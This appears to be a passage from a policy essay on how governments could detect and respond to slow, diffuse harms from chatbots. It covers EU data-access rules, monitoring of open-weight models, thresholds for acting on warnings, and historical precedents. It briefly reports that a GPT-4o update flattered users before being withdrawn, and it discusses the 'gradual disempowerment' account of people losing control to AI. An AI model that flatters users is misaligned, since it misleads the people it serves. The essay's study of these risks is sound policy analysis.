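| Rule | Whom it covers | What it provides | Who gets the information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Non-public data for research on risks to society | Approved researchers | Applications open since 29 October 2025 |
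| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Monitoring of each system throughout its life | The provider, and authorities that ask | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI code of practice | Companies that sign it | Monitoring of the most capable models after release | The company, the AI Office and selected evaluators | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |

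Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the provision most useful for studying slow, diffuse harms. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she works for a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding, can protect the data and will make her results freely available. The regulator sends the request to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The research must help people understand risks to society in the EU, which under the act include serious harm to mental wellbeing. A separate rule gives researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing that access.

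Lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act for social media, shops and search engines, so it is unclear how far it covers chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Designation would not automatically settle the most important question here, which is whether the act covers conversations that involve no web search. OpenAI could argue that an hour-long conversation about a user's marriage isn't part of a search engine if ChatGPT never searches the web.

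Article 72 of the AI Act says that the provider of a high-risk system must itself collect and analyse data on the system's performance to check whether the system still meets the legal requirements. A company that sells marking software to schools would have to check whether the marks remain accurate, but not whether pupils still learn to write. Ordinary chatbots are mostly outside the high-risk category.

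The code of practice helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused. Signatories must keep monitoring their most capable models after release and give independent evaluators access to them. But access to a model doesn't show how its users are changing, which is where a slow, diffuse harm would appear. An evaluator with unlimited access to Claude could test how it answers a lonely person but couldn't measure how lonely its users are. The code also concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

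Privacy should limit what any law allows. Joining a teenager's conversations to her school results would let researchers answer many questions, but a leak could harm her for the rest of her life. Stein and Dunlop caution that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. One solution is for a statistics office to join the two sets of records in a secure room, remove the names and release only results for large groups. Another is for researchers to send questions to the company and get totals back, as in Anthropic's pilot. The second approach exposes less personal data but leaves the company in charge of the measurement, so an outside auditor should at least rerun a few of the analyses.

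### Models that nobody hosts

Access rights only work if a company has the data. A company that publishes a model's weights may know how many times people have downloaded them, but one download can serve a single hobbyist or an app with a million users. According to Stein and colleagues, when an application runs an open-weight model on rented servers, a government could ask the host for figures, because the host processes the conversations. But when people run the model on their own computers, there are too many small hosts to ask. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracks the use of open models.

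Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, suggest monitoring AI systems from outside, without access to their weights, training data or internal logs. They would look for sudden jumps in the volume of AI-made text, the same structures and arguments recurring in unrelated places, invented personas that persist, and material that spreads from one platform to another. Where people publish AI-made text, this would work for open models too, and it might detect converging ideas or a flood of AI-written news. But the paper presents a framework and does not test it. The framework would also draw on data from a system's interface, such as aggregate usage statistics, which nobody is in a position to collect when a man talks every night to a companion that runs on his own laptop.

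Measuring people directly removes most of the need for usage logs. A handwritten essay shows how well a pupil writes without help, whichever model she uses at home, and researchers can ask a survey panel about apps that no regulator has heard of. Linking a change to AI is harder without logs, because researchers must rely on what people say about their use or on tracking software people agree to install.

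Heavy users may also switch products. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's million users are emotionally dependent on it, and the company responds by making it less affectionate. If half of those 10,000 people switch to an open-weight companion, the company's rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The company could publish that figure in good faith, and only a survey that followed people from one product to the next would find the 5,000 who left.

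## When is a warning strong enough to act on?

Suppose a long-running survey shows that heavy chatbot users see less of their friends each year. The trend may be a fluke or have another cause. If a government restricts chatbots in response, it may make a useful product worse for no benefit, but if it waits for better evidence, a real harm may grow. Demanding stricter proof prevents more false alarms but causes longer delays, so the right standard depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

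### How costs set the standard of proof

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real. *C* is the cost of acting when there is no harm, and *L* is the net loss that acting now would prevent if there is. On average, acting is better than waiting when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a needless restriction would cost $5 million and waiting would cost $45 million when the harm is real, it makes sense to act once the harm is more than 10% likely. At exactly 10%, nine in ten restrictions would be needless, but acting would still break even. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would be 90%.

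The harm done by waiting also changes over time, as another invented example shows. A country has 1,000 harbour pilots, who guide large ships into port, and AI now does much of their work. Each year, 100 more of the pilots can't do the job without it, because they are out of practice or are beginners who replaced someone experienced. If the authorities step in, the loss stops, and each pilot who still has the skill can teach one colleague a year.

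| Authorities act after | Pilots who still have the skill | Years needed to retrain the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 800 | 1 |
| 5 years | 500 | 1 |
| 8 years | 200 | 3 |
| 9 years | 100 | 4 |
| 10 years | 0 | Nobody is left to teach them |

Officials can wait from the second year to the fifth without adding to the retraining time, but if they wait from the ninth to the tenth, pilots lose the skill. If officials took seven years to confirm the trend and argued for two more about its cause, they would have one year left. They should therefore accept weaker evidence in year nine than in year two, but they can do that only if someone has been counting the pilots who still have the skill.

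How strong a warning needs to be also depends on the action it would trigger. A weak warning would justify having every pilot bring in one ship a month without AI, because the burden would be small and the authorities could drop the rule at any time. Banning AI from harbours would require much stronger evidence.

Estimates of *p* and *L* can depend on assumptions that few people notice. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on what AI policy can learn from the regulation of chemicals, describes how American agencies in the 1970s reached very different conclusions from the same studies. They had data on large doses in rats and had to guess the effect of tiny doses in people. The same problem could arise with chatbots. Suppose three hours of use a day raises someone's risk of depression by 3 percentage points. If harm is proportional to use, 15 minutes a day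 raises it by 0.25 points, which means 250,000 extra cases among 100 million light users. If less than an hour a day is harmless, which also fits the data on heavy users, there are no extra cases.

In 1983 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended separating the task of estimating a risk from the task of deciding what to do about it. Otherwise, officials may adjust the estimate to suit the policy they want, or present a political choice as a scientific finding. The essay recommends the same separation for AI. It also cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought that continually refining risk estimates could become a permanent excuse for delay.

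### How governments acted on ozone

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland published their theory and before anyone had established that ozone was declining. Other uses continued. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but not to cut CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted others to restrict spray cans too, while the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity. The two sides agreed to keep negotiating, and the British paper on Halley appeared two months later.

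Governments agreed to halve CFC use before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and required that it be halved by the end of the 1990s. On the same day, the ER-2 research aircraft was over Antarctica collecting some of the measurements that tied the ozone loss to chlorine.

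People disagree about how much the hole influenced the Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators left it out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. Bhartia and McPeters note that plans to phase out these chemicals began before the discovery, and they think the signing was arguably not a direct result of it. But they have no doubt that the hole made the public and policymakers much more willing to accept the cuts. The hole had far more influence if Deloitte's estimate is right that the Protocol would otherwise have come five to ten years later.

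Governments were already concerned when they signed the Vienna Convention, but not enough to agree on cuts. The ozone hole may still have influenced the negotiators who kept it off the agenda, since they could see pictures of it in the newspapers. Its influence on the later, stricter rules is easier to accept, because by then scientists had shown that chlorine was responsible for it.

Several things kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Spray cans could already use other propellants. For refrigerators, chemists knew of promising replacements that nobody yet produced on a large scale, and firm deadlines gave companies a reason to invest in them. (Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce.) Poorer countries got ten extra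 years to comply and, from 1990, financial help.

The Protocol also let member countries speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote after each regular scientific review, without negotiating a new treaty. They needed this power because halving CFC use would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 wealthier countries moved their deadline to 1996.

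AI resembles CFCs in some of these ways. A few companies run the most popular chatbots, but anyone can copy an open-weight model, unlike a chemical plant. People also want chatbot conversations for their own sake, which was not true of CFCs. Still, a substitute can be a safer version of the same product, such as the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish school trial.

### Why the European Environment Agency favours acting early

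The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects cases in which people knew enough to act and did not. In the Japanese city of Minamata, officials identified a severe nerve disease in 1956 and attributed it to waste from the Chisso chemical factory. The government did not stop the pollution or ban people from eating the fish. Chisso kept using the process responsible until 1968, when the government finally conceded that the mercury compound in the waste was the cause.

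In another case, water suppliers in New England installed more than 700 miles of plastic-lined pipes from the late 1960s, and in 1976 people discovered that a solvent called PCE was leaking from the lining into drinking water. Scientists had published plenty about the solvent's dangers before the first pipe was installed. The chapter on this case suggests that the problem may have been "a lack of clarity about what evidence will trigger action".

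An earlier volume, from 2001, drew twelve lessons from such cases, including long-term monitoring, comparing alternatives before choosing a technology, and acting on "reasonable grounds for concern" instead of delaying for more analysis. But the agency mostly chose cases in which the harm proved real, so they show that delay can be disastrous but not how often early warnings turn out to be right.

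Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 report, tried to fill this gap. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, and checked each against later scientific reviews. For a case to count as genuine, a government had to have acted on the suspected risk, and there had to be at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Their list of cases breaks down like this:

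| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

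Only four of the 88 cases are genuine false alarms. This is good evidence that critics often call real or unresolved dangers false alarms, but weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. If half of the undecided cases proved harmless, and governments had acted on all of them, there would be 20 false alarms instead of four. The definition also leaves out harm that an alarm does without any regulation, such as the drop in vaccinations among British children after the MMR scare. Some of the verdicts are questionable too. The chapter lists the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, but the US Food and Drug Administration considers it safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

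Their account of the harm false alarms do is more useful for AI. The warning about food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, was a genuine false alarm, but delaying approval did consumers little harm because better hygiene could provide much of the same protection. As with CFCs, having an alternative reduced the harm that acting on a mistaken warning could do.

### Radio, comics and television

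Fears about new media have a poor record. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She found that the keenest listeners and viewers were more nervous and slept worse. Today many parents would be delighted if their children listened to radio plays. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes four stages that such fears tend to go through:

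1. A technology spreads quickly among young people, and adults blame it for some trend that already worries them.
2. Politicians promise to protect children and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no shared theory that connects the new technology with earlier ones. They ask whether it harms children in general, and only later which children, which content and how.
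4. Before they can answer, another technology arrives and everyone's attention moves to it.

Action taken during a panic can also fail to fix the problem. In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped lead to laws restricting them. Teenage aggression remained a problem, and people went on to blame television and then video games. Orben points out that such campaigns can distract politicians from harder subjects, such as inequality. Under the precautionary principle, a company must show that its product is harmless before selling it. Orben considers this an extreme solution that tends to ignore a technology's benefits.

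This history is a good reason to distrust a warning that rests on a correlation and general alarm. Nervous children may have been drawn to crime dramas, just as lonely people may be drawn to chatbots. But the history doesn't show that the earlier fears were all wrong. People stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, not because anyone had proved radio safe, and researchers still disagree about social media after two decades of work. Some of the evidence on AI, notably the randomised trials on learning, is also much better than Preston's, though the evidence linking chatbots to loneliness is closer to hers.

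David Collingridge argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harmful effects are obvious, society has usually built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Orben takes this argument seriously and doesn't conclude that governments should wait. She discusses Collingridge's idea of a "science court", in which experts and affected groups would judge the available evidence and recommend a policy before scientists agree. Other researchers would then monitor the policy continually so that the government could correct it.

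### Will society still be able to respond?

People who write about AI disagree about whether to wait before acting on a warning, partly because they disagree about whether governments and the public will still be able to correct a mistake later.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that they will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies change society over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work before they benefit. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. They also cite an August 2024 finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI use has grown a lot since then, so the figure now only weakly supports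 their view.

*AI as Normal Technology* still takes slow harms seriously. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, job losses in particular occupations, declining trust and a weaker free press matter far more than the catastrophes that dominate AI safety research. It recommends that governments reduce uncertainty by funding research and monitoring how people use AI. Its broader aim is resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage from whatever happens. This includes early warning systems, reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and support for institutions that AI may weaken.

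They object to setting policy by multiplying probabilities by costs, as in the formula above, because AI has no record of similar cases from which to calculate a probability. The objection is strongest for human extinction, their main example, and weaker for a loss of skill, which researchers can measure. They also think governments should avoid restricting people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. That would rule out limiting chatbots on a hunch, but governments could still investigate whether the hunch was right.

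Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that society will keep its ability to correct mistakes. Their reasoning runs like this:

1. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more of this work, organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
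3. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, who also lose the power to strike.
4. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to restrain them.

No AI system has to plan any of this. The usual remedies could also make people more dependent. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they rely on its goodwill just as it needs them less. The economy may grow rapidly throughout, so ordinary statistics could look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure human influence directly, for example through AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create.

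This argument describes how people could lose influence, but it doesn't measure how far that has gone. It also leaves open the point at which human influence becomes critically weak. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence. If progress stalled, or if people remained necessary for enough kinds of work, the argument would be much weaker.

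Evidence over the coming years could favour one view or the other:

| What to measure | If society can still adapt | If people are losing influence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income that goes to workers | Stays near its long-run level, about 60% in the United States | Falls for years while the economy grows |
| Decisions made with AI advice | Managers and officials often overrule the AI | They approve nearly everything |
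| Working without AI during an outage | Slower but possible | Impossible for more and more organisations |
| Time from proof of a harm to its correction | Stays about the same | Gets longer as dependence on AI grows |

The last measure is probably the most informative, because it tests the ability to respond, which the two sides dispute. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, which is encouraging, but that fault was sudden, users noticed it, and it was easy to reverse. A better test would be how quickly a company corrects a harm that its users enjoy. The income measure is harder to interpret, since workers' share can also fall because of trade or weaker unions.

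Both views support many of the same policies for the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor want monitoring because it reduces uncertainty, while Kulveit and colleagues want it because people may later be unable to act on what they learn. They disagree more about restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that tight central control of AI would concentrate power. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI may buy time, but expect companies and countries to evade them as the profits from doing so grow.

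### Agreeing on the response in advance

In 1976 American health officials had a chance to respond to a threat in stages. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Officials recommended vaccinating the entire population. A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this.

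About 40 million people got the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The programme cost over $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost about as much again. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was clearly wrong at the time. Some officials had also argued that distributing stored vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill, but when a harm builds up over years, there is usually time to check the evidence again before acting.

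A second look can make a large difference. Suppose researchers test 1,000 suspected harms, of which 50 are real. Their test detects 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- After one test, they have flagged 45 real harms and about 48 false ones, so a flagged harm is real slightly less than half the time.
- After a second, independent test of the flagged harms, about 40 real ones and two false ones remain, so about 94% are real.

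After one signal, a restriction is worthwhile only if imposing it needlessly would do less damage than the harm it might prevent. After two, it is worthwhile even if imposing it needlessly would do about 17 times as much damage as that harm, provided the two signals come from tests that share no source of error.

A plan based on this might have three stages:

| Evidence | Response | Who could order it | When to review it |
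|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor passes a limit set in advance | Check the data and have another team repeat the measurement | The company for its own logs, a statistics office for surveys | Within three months |
| A second, independent measure agrees | Run a randomised trial of a changed product, or temporarily restrict use by the group most at risk | The company, or a regulator with the legal power | After a year, when the restriction ends unless somebody renews it |
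| The trial shows that the change reduces harm | Require the change permanently | A regulator or parliament | Every few years |

Setting the limits for action in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an inconvenient figure or for a politician to exploit a frightening one. It also lets people argue about the trade-offs before they know whom the result will hurt. The limits could still be wrong, so the people in charge need a way to change them and should record their reasons when they do.

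The University of Cambridge describes a similar proposal by Orben and Matias, called "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, affected people or members of the public would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy. Researchers would test remedies while still investigating the harm. If a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests, the panel would require less evidence. This would remove an incentive for secrecy, although the panel would have to distinguish obstruction from a legitimate refusal to hand over private conversations.

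Some rules and policies already contain triggers, mostly for other purposes. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours when the company knows that the user is a minor. The trigger is clear, and it addresses a harm that may build up with use, but it responds only to a few hours of one child's use. If average use among teenagers doubled in a year, the rule would require more reminders but no other action.

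The European Commission has broader powers under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk to society, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Effects on public health can count as such a risk, so a slow harm might qualify, but the article sets no measured level of harm at which the Commission must investigate. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on mental wellbeing every year and reduce the risks they find. It lets the platforms largely judge for themselves which effects are serious, subject to audits and the Commission's supervision.

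AI companies also use triggers in their safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards a model must have if it develops them. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list, including manipulation over a series of conversations. This is closer to a slow harm, but the trigger is still what the model can do in a test. A framework for slow harms would need a trigger based on what happens to users, such as a fall in their scores on tests taken without AI, found in two separate samples.

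Regulators and companies would have to coordinate the second stage. If one company restricted late-night use after two signals about sleep, its users could move to a rival within minutes, and the company would lose money without anyone sleeping better. A regulator could apply the restriction to every large service at once. Before that, a single company could test the restriction on a random tenth of its users, provided researchers also asked them how much they used other chatbots.
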